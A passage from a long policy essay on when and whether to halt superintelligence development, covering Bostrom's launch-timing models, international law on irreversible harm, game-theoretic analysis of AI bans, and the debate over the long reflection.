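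His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

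which holds for any x below about 97%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom then lets the world choose a launch date. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r as safety work advances. People die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before the launch and m₁ of about 0.07% a year after a successful one. The launch date that maximises expected years of life is

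t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. People should wait as long as another year of safety work adds more to their chances than another year of ordinary deaths takes away. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a wait of about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year and about four years if it halves every year. If it falls by only 1% a year, the formula recommends launching at once, because the work is too slow to be worth waiting for.

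According to Bostrom, caring less about distant years, or being averse to gambling with one's life, usually lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it. He also argues that safety work will be most productive just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

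Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier, before AI can automate AI research. Their position differs from Bostrom's on when the danger begins. In Bostrom's models, the catastrophe happens at launch, which assumes that a developer can safely hold a finished system while studying it. If building the system is itself the irreversible step, pausing after it is built would not be safe, and the productive period of testing may never come.

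Pausing unilaterally also lets rivals advance, and Bostrom estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead. He thinks that if the United States and China were level when dangerous systems were about to appear, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. He worries more about a long ban, which might become permanent or push development into uncooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the ban, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. These dangers depend on who enforces a halt and on the conditions governments set for ending it.

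### Counting future people

The 97% figure depends on an enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence extended average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would put the highest acceptable risk at 33%. The calculation also uses only the average, so a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the survivors could live 1,400 years would pass, because it would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept such a plan. Bostrom's later models allow for people valuing extra years less as their lives get longer, and he discusses how the best launch date differs between groups. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch.

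Others object to what the models measure. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter pointed out that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself says the analysis does not support any particular policy.

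The largest disagreement is over which people count. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which considers only people who already exist. He wrote in the discussion that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that he thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. An *impersonal* view also counts people who would live in the future if humanity survives.

Bostrom took the impersonal view in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". If humanity could eventually settle space, every year of delay loses an immense number of possible lives. But extinction would lose the whole future, which could be so long that a delay loses only a tiny part of it. If civilisation could last a billion years at a constant level of welfare, a ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than that. Bostrom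 concluded that even very long delays can be justified when they make survival more likely.

The two views lead to very different waits for the same AI risk because different losses during the delay matter on each view. Suppose the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of its current value. On the person-affecting view, the best wait under Bostrom's 2026 formula is about eight months. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would replace the individual death rate in the formula with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year before the launch and zero after a successful one, the best wait is about 29 years. The inputs are guesses, so neither result should be used to set a date.

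Waiting carries risks even when future people are counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from launching AI against the other dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. This is a reason not to leave the decision to any one leader, particularly an elderly one who hopes to live for centuries.

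The person-affecting view can support a long delay if effective anti-ageing treatments are on the way without AGI. Bostrom finds that existing people could then wait much longer, perhaps 50 years, because most would still be alive at the end. Specialised medical AI might help produce these treatments, so a halt that exempted it would harm existing people less than a halt on all AI progress, although clinical trials would still take time.

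Both sides can also accept that a delay normally leaves humanity able to build superintelligence later, whereas extinction removes that choice for everyone. People who die during a delay still permanently lose any benefits superintelligence would have brought them. How much the difference should matter against tens of millions of deaths a year is a moral question that a better forecast of AI progress would not answer.

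### "Serious or irreversible damage" in international law

International law treats irreversible harm as a reason to act under uncertainty. Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* directs states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Lawyers call this the *precautionary principle*. During climate negotiations in 1991, an ambassador from Vanuatu had warned against waiting for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The principle concerns delay in regulating, whereas in Arrow and Fisher's argument the developer is the one who waits.

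The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle does not distinguish degrees of irreversibility, and it covers serious damage even if it is reversible. The principle does not ban anything by itself, but Druzin and colleagues argue that it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They say that experts' alarm about AI meets the principle's threshold, and that treaties have already extended precaution beyond the environment to chemicals, biotechnology and health. They also cite the right to life, which can require governments to protect people from foreseeable threats.

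Scholars who would extend the precautionary principle to AI also cite legal authority against their position. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that under general international law it applied only to the environment. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself require the party proposing an activity to prove that it is safe. More recent decisions give precaution stronger support. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must apply it when greenhouse gases threaten the oceans, but that is still an environmental case. Extending the principle to AI remains an argument by scholars, and if a halt would lead to many deaths,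 opponents could argue that precaution counts against the halt as well.

The duty to prevent *transboundary harm*, meaning harm that activities in one state cause in another, fits AI better in some respects. The International Law Commission's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* cover harm to people, property or the environment. They also count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk that states must address, and many experts describe the danger from superintelligence in those terms. But the articles cover harm from an activity's physical consequences, so they fit an engineered pathogen more easily than a manipulative chatbot. The United Nations page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

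Customary law, which grows out of states' practice, can still bind them. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the International Court of Justice confirmed in its 2025 climate opinion that states must use all means reasonably available to prevent environmental harm. The court called for "stringent" care over climate change and held that a state can have this duty even when its contribution is insignificant on its own. A similar rule for AI would cover countries whose companies each add only a little to a shared danger.

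Some lawyers have begun to apply the duty to software. Walton, in the Yale Law Journal, extends it to low-intensity cyberattacks, and Coco and Dias (2023), in *'Handle with Care'*, examine the care that states owe when they use AI. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. It notes that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, that states usually answer only for harm they could foresee, and that no central body enforces the rules. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology executives now make international legal efforts urgent.

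Liability is a weak remedy for irreversible harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) finds that the law on compensation for cross-border AI harm is underdeveloped, but even well-developed law could not compensate an extinct species or force an entrenched dictator to pay. Courts would have to intervene beforehand, and they have been cautious about doing so. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening the MOX nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The tribunal declined, but ordered the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks.

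## Why parties may agree on what to avoid when they disagree on what to seek

Courts rarely stop an irreversible action in advance, so prevention depends mostly on governments agreeing to it. The case for starting with prevention assumes that governments with different ideas of a good future can still agree on which outcomes are bad. A small voting example shows how that could happen.

Suppose three blocs of countries must choose among three visions, X, Y and Z, for a world with superintelligence. They rank the possibilities like this:

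| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | X | Y | Z | Catastrophe |
| Bloc B | Y | Z | X | Catastrophe |
| Bloc C | Z | X | Y | Catastrophe |

Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, vote on three visions, X, Y and Z. X beats Y with the votes of A and C, Y beats Z with the votes of A and B, and Z beats X with the votes of B and C. Every vision loses to another, so a majority vote cannot settle which to pursue. If the blocs vote on two visions and then put the winner against the third, the third wins, so they would probably fight over the order of the votes. But all three blocs would vote for any of the visions over catastrophe.

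The blocs could also leave the question open. If each bloc likes this option less than its own vision but more than the other two, it beats every vision by two votes to one. Real preferences need not form a cycle, and governments do not settle such matters by simple votes, but the example shows that blocs can agree not to let anyone choose a goal for them even when they cannot agree on one themselves.

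### Hating an outcome and refusing a gamble

Rankings leave out how much a bloc would risk for its first choice. Suppose each bloc values its own victory at 1, the open status quo at 0.6 and anything else at 0. If bloc A races to build superintelligence and wins safely with probability p, racing is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Holding back is worth 0.6 to A if the others also hold back, so A races when its chance of success, p, is above 0.6. At p = 0.7, A accepts a 30% chance of failure, and any such failure could be catastrophic. So every bloc can sincerely rank catastrophe last and still take a large risk of it.

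Distrust further lowers the threshold at which A will race. If A thinks the status quo has only a 50% chance of lasting when A holds back, holding back is worth 0.3, and A will race at any p above 0.3.

These numbers rest on the strong assumption that defeat by a rival is no better than catastrophe. If defeat is instead worth 0 and catastrophe −c, and racing brings A a 70% chance of safe victory, a 10% chance of defeat and a 20% chance of catastrophe, then racing is worth 0.7 − 0.2c. A then holds back if c is above 0.5. Most people would presumably put c much higher, since they could live under a rival's system and might outlast it. But some governments describe defeat as the end of everything they stand for, and if they mean it, their c is close to zero.

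A poll that asks whether people fear extinction measures their aversion to that outcome, but not how much risk of it they would accept in return for some benefit. To measure that, the poll would have to state odds, for instance by asking whether people would accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for a 95% chance of curing most diseases. It should also ask whether their answer would change if another country went ahead anyway. The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so people who would accept a 5% risk and people who would accept none could both sign it.

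### When a ban can enforce itself

Even parties that agree on a ban may gain by breaking it. In *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished two kinds of problem by whether parties have this incentive. In a *dilemma of common interests*, parties who act separately reach a result they all like less than another they could have reached together. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Each party gains by cheating, so an agreement has to define cheating and let the others detect it quickly.

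In a *dilemma of common aversions*, the parties all want to avoid a particular outcome but may prefer different alternatives. For example, two drivers who reach a crossroads together both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. A rule that gives priority to the driver on the right solves the problem with little policing, because a driver who ignores it risks a crash.

An AI ban can resemble either problem, depending on what the parties believe. Suppose two blocs each think they would win safely 80% of the time if they raced alone. If both race, each wins 35% of the time and catastrophe follows in the remaining 30%. With the original values, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

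| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.8 |
| **A races** | 0.8, 0 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Each bloc does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer the outcome where neither races (0.6 each) to the one where both do (0.35 each). This is a dilemma of common interests, so a ban would need monitoring.

Now suppose both blocs believe that whoever builds superintelligence dies along with everyone else:

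| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Nobody gains by racing, so a ban would largely enforce itself. Both blocs also have the same first choice of outcome, which makes this easier than a dilemma of common aversions and closer to what Stein treats as a situation without conflict.

The blocs would be in an intermediate case, an assurance game, if racing alone succeeded half the time and each bloc won 20% of the time when both raced. Each would then hold back if it expected the other to. Stein gives extradition as an example in his later book, *Why Nations Cooperate*. Some states were content to return fugitives on an informal promise of reciprocity, while others wanted a treaty to make that behaviour predictable.

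Much of the argument about bans is therefore about the value of p. If Anyone Builds It describes superintelligence as "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp", which implies that p is near zero for everybody.

Even the second table overstates how far a ban would enforce itself. In Stein's strict sense, a rule is self-enforcing only if breaking it harms the violator immediately, and the harm comes from the breach itself rather than from other people's reaction to it. If a superintelligence killed its makers, the harm would come from the breach itself, but it would not be immediate. Larger training runs and more automated research could bring profits and military advantages for years before the fatal step. Developers who feared that step could still move gradually towards it, so others would have to monitor their progress.

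The two blocs may also disagree about which table describes their situation. If A believes the first table applies and B believes the second does, B cannot deter A by threatening to race in return, because B thinks racing would kill its own people. B would need another penalty, such as cutting off trade or chips. Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of international regimes*, warn that working out which game the states are playing can be as hard as solving it. They also note that states can sometimes maintain limits on activities such as fishing or nuclear testing without a central authority. But most international arrangements have at least a small body to settle disputes, collect information or watch for breaches.

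A problem can look like a shared aversion when it is not. No herder wants a common pasture ruined, but according to *Why Nations Cooperate*, each would rather help ruin it than hold back while others use it up. A government might feel the same about AI if it feared being dominated more than it feared a catastrophe.

A shared interest in avoiding an outcome can also turn into a dispute over who gets what. For years countries shared the radio spectrum by claiming vacant frequencies, since nobody wanted interference. As the spectrum filled, some latecomers preferred interference to having no frequency at all, and poorer countries demanded planned allocation. A ban that shut late-developing countries out of advanced AI could produce similar resentment, even among governments that had at first welcomed the ban.

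### Bargaining over the terms

Stein's dilemma of common aversions appears in full once two blocs agree that they want a halt but disagree about its terms. Suppose A is ahead and wants to halt now, while B wants to halt in two years, after catching up. If they fail to agree, development continues and ends in disaster:

| | B backs a halt now | B backs a halt in two years |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs a halt now** | 0.7, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
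| **A backs a halt in two years** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.7 |

Once they have settled on either date, neither gains by backing the other one. The difficulty is choosing the date.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every international agreement begins with a bargaining problem, because states must choose among many possible terms before they can enforce any. He also finds that when states expect to deal with each other for decades, agreements are easier to enforce because states have more to lose by cheating. But agreements are also harder to reach, because states that must live with the terms for that long have a reason to hold out for better ones.

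In his model, two states each hold out for a different deal until one gives in. State 1 gets x from the deal it prefers and y from the other, and state 2 gets 1 − x and 1 − y. Going without a deal costs them c₁ and c₂ a year, and they discount the future at a rate r. If neither gives in immediately, the expected wait is

T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If the gap between the deals is as wide as possible, each state's yearly costs are 5, and the discount rate is 10%, the expected wait is one year. At a discount rate of 2%, the expected wait rises to five years, and the chance of a deal within the first year falls from 63% to 18%. Fearon notes that the model also allows shorter waits, and that it leaves out splitting the difference, which states can often do.

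An AI ban would give governments plenty to hold out over:

- *Who halts.* A ban could cover every country or only those with frontier developers. It could cover military projects or leave them out, and it might or might not let countries that halt buy advanced chips.
- *At what level.* A limit well above today's best models lets the countries behind catch up. A limit at or below them would make the leaders stop first, and perhaps withdraw systems that their companies already sell.
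- *Whose lead.* An immediate halt would preserve the American lead, perhaps for as long as it lasted. China could reasonably ask for something in return, and American politicians would have trouble explaining why they had given it.

The ban is meant to prevent something permanent, so its terms could matter for a very long time. Fearon expects bargaining to be hardest in such cases.

The early Cold War shows how this can happen. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon takes this to mean that Washington wanted the arms race to end but expected better terms later. An American president who thought Chinese developers were running short of chips could reason the same way today.

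Bargainers also tend to wait until the last possible moment to concede. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. AI has no such visible deadline, because nobody knows when the first irreversible step will become possible. Negotiators who plan to concede just before it may do so too late. A risk of catastrophe during the talks makes being without an agreement more dangerous, so it should encourage earlier concessions, but only from negotiators who believe in the risk.

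Governments that mainly care about being ahead of each other find it harder to agree, since any term that helps one hurts the other. *Why Nations Cooperate* is therefore pessimistic about arms control, predicting that negotiations will stop an arms race only when one state is willing to accept a somewhat inferior position.

All this weakens the case for prevention but does not refute it. States must also bargain over a common goal, and their preferred terms may be further apart. If each state bears yearly costs of 0.5 and the discount rate is 10%, Fearon's formula gives an expected wait of almost seven years when the gap between the two deals is 0.8, and about 13 months when it is 0.2. So a ban should be easier to agree on than a common goal if the parties care less about which version of the ban they get than about which goal they pursue. That seems likely for a ban on engineered pandemics,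 because hardly anyone would be worse off under one version than another. It is much less clear for a halt to frontier AI, because the halt would preserve the leader's advantage, which might determine who shapes the future once the halt ends.

Less is at stake in a shorter agreement. Fearon expects states to settle quickly when they negotiate something brief, such as joint action to stabilise a currency. By the same reasoning, a pause of a few months should be easier to negotiate than an open-ended ban, even though the two texts could be nearly identical. The parties would have to bargain again when the pause ended, and some might use it to prepare to race.

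### Avoiding harm and seeking the best result

Political scientists studying how government departments work together made a similar distinction. *Negative coordination* means checking a plan with others and dropping it if they object. *Positive coordination* means searching together for the best overall plan and agreeing on how to share the gains. Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf observed both in the German federal bureaucracy, where a ministry normally had to design its proposals so that other ministries would not object. *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* (Scharpf and Mohr, 1994) finds that negative coordination takes little effort but achieves little. Positive coordination can achieve much more, but it requires trust, and the effort involved grows quickly as more parties join.

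Positive coordination is difficult partly because it calls for opposite kinds of behaviour. The parties have to share information openly to find the best plan, but each has a reason to hide what it knows and how much it wants a deal so that it gets a good share of the gains. A secretive party can easily exploit an open one. This supports the modest approach of agreeing first on what nobody may do, since that takes much less candour than designing a future together.

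Agreement also tends to be easier early on. Scharpf and Mohr describe competing firms that could do research together because all were still far from having anything to sell. Committees find it fairly easy to set technical telecommunications standards before products exist, and very hard once rival products are on the market. If states behave similarly, the best time to agree on superintelligence was before anyone knew who would lead, and a rule about self-replicating space probes should be easier to negotiate now than after one country has a design.

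A serious weakness of negative coordination is that every additional veto makes change harder. If the parties' interests are unrelated, a proposal that suits one party has a 50% chance of suiting a second, a 25% chance of suiting two others, and about a 0.2% chance of suiting nine others. The odds should be better where everyone faces the same danger, because their interests are then related. But vetoes protect whatever already exists. Scharpf and Mohr point out that if circumstances worsen, anyone who benefits from the old arrangement can block an adjustment. In AI, the existing arrangement is that companies may build what they like, so requiring everyone's consent to a ban would protect the race. Requiring consent is useful only if it applies to taking the dangerous step.

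In the simulations, a mixture worked best. Small groups searched for good plans among themselves, but they needed outsiders' consent and could compensate those who would lose. For AI, the United States and China would work out a halt together and then offer other countries something for accepting it, such as access to safe systems. The simulations assume that outsiders can refuse, but most countries could not stop a deal between the two powers, so they might get much less than the simulations suggest.

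### Leaving the reasons unsettled

Parties can agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that judges and other participants in legal disputes routinely do this. They agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without settling the deeper principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with an observation by John Stuart Mill that people who differ about ultimate ends often agree on secondary ones.

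For example, a Christian who regards human life as sacred and a utilitarian concerned with future welfare could both support a treaty limiting training runs, and its preamble would not need to give a justification they both accept.

Sunstein's theory does not favour prohibitions as such. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he describes a second kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it covers. Such phrases make it possible to write constitutions. "People-centred AI" and "no catastrophic AI" are both phrases of this kind, though only the second is negative. Governments could sign either and then argue about every case. A limit on the number of calculations per training run, by contrast, is a particular rule that inspectors can apply. A rule seems to need precision as much as negative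 wording to survive disagreement about ultimate ends.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted cooperation between researchers who worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worried about much more powerful future systems. They write that such an agreement is useful when people are unlikely to resolve a disagreement soon but share urgent practical problems. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement of this method. They also describe a group of technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences, stayed largely in agreement on specific policies, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

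Stix and Maas had in mind two camps of scholars, who had no military forces and would gain influence by cooperating. States have more to lose if an agreement fails. Stix and Maas see these agreements as stopgaps that can break down or turn out too vague. Disagreements about reasons that the parties left unsettled can also return when circumstances change. If AI cured a major disease during a halt, a government that had joined because it feared unemployment might want to continue the halt, while one that had joined because it feared extinction might accept an exception for medical systems. The treaty's wording would not resolve this disagreement.

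### Starting from the worst

The political theorist Judith Shklar based her theory of politics on a *summum malum*, or greatest evil, rather than a highest good. For her this evil was cruelty and the fear it causes, and Kaufmann, in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, quotes her description of it as something "which all of us know and would avoid if only we could". Ashenden and Hess, in an essay excerpted on the history website Bunk, describe her view as a wager that people could share an understanding of what they wanted to avoid without agreeing on how to live.

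Michael Walzer, a political philosopher who sympathised with Shklar, doubted that a purely negative politics was possible. In *On Negative Politics* he compares her liberalism to a bulwark and asks what it protects. If people only want to stay alive, surrendering to a tyrant is sometimes their best option. Those who resist are usually defending something more, such as their families, their religion or their political independence.

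The objection matters for AI because some ways of preventing extinction are frightening. A treaty concerned only with survival would succeed if one government ruled the world and banned all dangerous research. Most countries would want to rule out that result too, but then they would have to say what makes a government illegitimate, and their answers would differ. Countries are much more likely to agree on avoiding extinction than on avoiding "tyranny", because several governments would define tyranny in a way that covers their rivals but not themselves.

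Walzer thinks negative politics can still work. People with very different ways of life can face the same kind of enemy, and he would defend even a society ruled by priests or landlords against terrorists. He suggests using "liberal" as an adjective. A liberal monarchist and a liberal socialist want different things, but both accept limits on how they may pursue them. Similarly, a communist government and a capitalist one could keep their own aims and agree not to pursue them by building machines that nobody can control.

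He also warns that a movement that begins in fear can end up under someone else's control. He writes that many revolutions began as efforts to restrain a ruler's power before people with a harsher programme took them over. A global body that monitored computing could be vulnerable to the same kind of takeover, because whoever controlled it would have a reason to find new dangers.

### Majority, unanimity and the people who disagree

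Some people oppose a halt because they think the danger, and so the value of p, is small. Better evidence might change their minds. Others accept that the danger is real and still want superintelligence soon. Bostrom calculates that a gamble most people would refuse could be rational for someone with a fatal illness, who may have no other hope of recovery. A few people would not regard human extinction as the worst outcome, provided that our AI successors lived well. So although all the blocs in the table rank catastrophe last, some individuals do not.

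A patient may choose dangerous surgery because the patient bears the risk. Launching a superintelligence would impose its risk on everybody, including people who had refused it. This seems a good reason to forbid the launch, even if only a minority had refused. It gives a majority no reason to stop anyone from arguing for superintelligence, campaigning to repeal the ban or using AI systems that carry no such risk.

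The dissenters can reply that a ban also imposes on them, since it may deny them a cure. The ban is easier to justify if, as many people think, killing someone is much worse than failing to provide an uncertain cure. A strict utilitarian, who counts only results, would have to compare the numbers. Besides exempting medical AI, the majority could reduce the conflict by spending heavily on research into the diseases in question. Scharpf and Mohr recommend this kind of compensation for people who lose from a plan.

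The effect of requiring unanimity depends on the default. One enthusiastic country can keep superintelligence legal if building it is permitted until everyone agrees to ban it, while one cautious country can block it forever if it is forbidden until everyone agrees to allow it. Weitzman's rule for geoengineering suggests the second default for a step that might kill everyone, though it would let a very large majority overrule the last objectors. But no global rule forbids building superintelligence today, so supporters of a ban must first change the default.

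Simple majority voting would not settle the details either, because majorities can cycle among the terms of a ban just as they can among visions. Suppose blocs A, B and C start by sharing the cost of a halt equally. A and B can vote to pay 25% each and leave C with 50%. C can then offer A a deal in which A pays nothing, C pays 25% and B pays 75%. B can respond by proposing that A and B pay half each and C nothing, and C will vote for that. Whenever at least two blocs are paying something, those two can pay less by shifting costs onto the third. Requiring unanimity would stop the cycle, but each bloc could then refuse to sign until the others paid more.

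In practice, the rule would probably depend on power, since every country able to build a superintelligence would have to consent or yield to pressure. Fearon notes that in talks among many states, a country that holds out risks being left out of the deal. France and Germany used this threat against Britain when they negotiated the Single European Act, a 1986 treaty on the common market. The threat would work on countries that want what the agreement offers and that the others can do without, but not on the United States or China, because if either refused, the others would have no halt worth joining.

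A majority of the world's people could support a ban and still fail to get one. A ban could also pass over the objections of people with a great deal to lose. A regular vote on renewing it would give those people a chance to persuade the rest, but would do little for anyone who expected to die before the next vote.

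## An ideal as a direction: the long reflection, viatopia and what is feasible

Governments deciding whether to renew a ban need some idea of what the extra time is for. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord think humanity should have a *long reflection*, a period in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. How much coordination it takes depends on whether the long reflection is a state the world must reach and maintain or a direction to move in.

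### Ten thousand years of debate

MacAskill first described the long reflection mainly as a state. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) quotes a 2018 interview in which he imagined "10 billion people, debating and working on these issues for 10,000 years". In that state, humanity would have cut the risk of extinction almost to zero and would know far more than it does now, but would not yet have tried to settle other stars. Ten thousand years is 0.001% of a billion years, and MacAskill compared it to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. He hoped that people with different values would find a goal they could all support. Failing that, they might compromise, with one part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and another to pure bliss.

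Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) makes the long reflection the second of three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of permanent catastrophe to a very low level, then reflects, and then pursues the best future it can. Ord guesses that it would be worth reflecting for centuries or more before making any major irreversible change. He expects ordinary life and most kinds of progress to continue during this time, and compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects also ran for centuries.

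Some of Ord's remarks, mostly in the book's notes, make the idea looser still. Before each bold step that might be irreversible, people would only have to be confident enough about the general kind of future they wanted, and would not have to have finished reflecting. Ord suggests a principle of minimising *lock-in*, a state of affairs that has become very hard to change for a very long time. Under this principle, some options are bad because they would remove many others, and deliberate extinction is the extreme case. Ord would delay such options or require a large supermajority for them, rather than rule them out, in case people later found good reasons to choose one. He also accepts that some ethical questions may be too urgent to wait until humanity is safe.

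### How much would have to stop

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* collects the main passages of a critique that the economist Robin Hanson published in October 2021. Hanson points out that many small local choices move together and, within a few decades, add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, such as the spread of the car. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require much more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks this would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static society and come to see it as proper. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could stop that from happening, and the regime might last forever.

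Ord's supermajority rule would increase that last danger if it applied to ending the whole period. The danger is smaller if people vote on each irreversible step separately, because failing to approve one step then doesn't block the others.

In an online forum, one reader asked who would stop people from unilaterally taking steps with long-term effects, and could think only of a totalitarian world government. Another participant replied that most such steps could go ahead. The long reflection would have to prevent only those that might be major and irreversible mistakes. People could still do anything minor and anything they were already confident was good. Not everyone would have to do philosophy, since many would contribute just by keeping the economy going.

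This reply makes the task much smaller, because most of the gradual change that worries Hanson could continue. But a single powerful actor could take some of the remaining steps alone, so somebody would still have to stop that actor. The participant who replied admitted that nobody has a detailed answer, and added that a humanity safe enough to begin the reflection would probably have found one along the way. That may be true, but it doesn't help a government that has to start now.

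The rule in the reply also forbids more than preventive coordination does, because it blocks a step until people are confident that it is not a mistake, even if few of them think the result would be bad. If most governments liked the idea of sending settlers to another star, the rule would still forbid it while serious doubts remained, and a sceptic could always ask for more study.

People who discussed Hanson's critique also disagreed about which changes to allow. One commenter would have allowed any change that was reversible in principle. Another answered that with enough money and coordination almost everything short of extinction is reversible, so the test would exclude very little. A third imagined that medicine could stop ageing within a hundred years, and doubted that any society would pay for research into Alzheimer's disease while banning, for a thousand years, every treatment that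 let people live past 120.

### What Ord has said since

Ord replied to Hanson's line of criticism in 2026, in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He called it a "straw man" to suppose that the long reflection would ban all new technology until it was over. He would have people delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity through the galaxy, until they were sure that the risk was low, had worked out a safer version, or had concluded that they could not avoid the risk. They could then take the step before the reflection ended. Ord would not set up a formal process, because it might get stuck, and he notes that philosophy has advanced for three thousand years without one. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord did not mean the long reflection as an exact proposal.

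In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord applies similar thinking to AI. He prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause because a moratorium stays in place until someone makes a compelling case for lifting it, whereas development resumes automatically after a pause. He also thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. By that standard, "most parties" would mean a majority of people, though no existing institution could ask them.

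Ord thinks moral norms could achieve some of what critics believe would require a world government. Scientists do not clone humans, even though inspectors don't watch every laboratory, because most researchers don't want to. This is encouraging, but such norms sometimes fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, which most of his colleagues thought was wrong. His breach directly affected very few people, but a single breach of a norm against superintelligence could affect everyone.

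World government is also only one way humanity might keep control of its future. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* lists two others, strong global coordination and *defensive advantage*, meaning that it is easier to hold something than to seize it. With a large enough defensive advantage, a country could stay out of a race without losing what it has. This would help against conquest, but not against a rival's accident that killed everyone.

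### Whether the debate would last, and go well

In the August 2020 essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that people could keep the reflection going. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and each would have to give up gains for descendants more distant in time from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. A group that expected a great reward for settling the galaxy first would be tempted to break the agreement. Others who foresaw this would have less reason to keep it.

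If the chance that somebody breaks the agreement is 0.1% a year, the reflection has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. The yearly risk would have to be below 0.007% for the reflection to have even odds of lasting ten thousand years.

A shorter reflection would be much easier to protect, and the proposed length has fallen a great deal. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take seriously that weeks or months might be enough, because AI would do much of the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted thought might achieve more in a few years than humans alone could in a thousand. Torges argues that AI can speed up learning, but that people's values change at human speed. If so, a reflection of a few months might settle many factual questions but leave most political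 disagreements unresolved.

The short version also depends on having very advanced AI first. *For A Deep Reflection* relies on superintelligence to help plan what humanity does next, whereas Ord meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, with help from narrower and safer tools such as programs that prove theorems. Ord's version would therefore need a treaty against building superintelligence, while the short version would allow someone to build it but require stopping them from using it to decide everything else.

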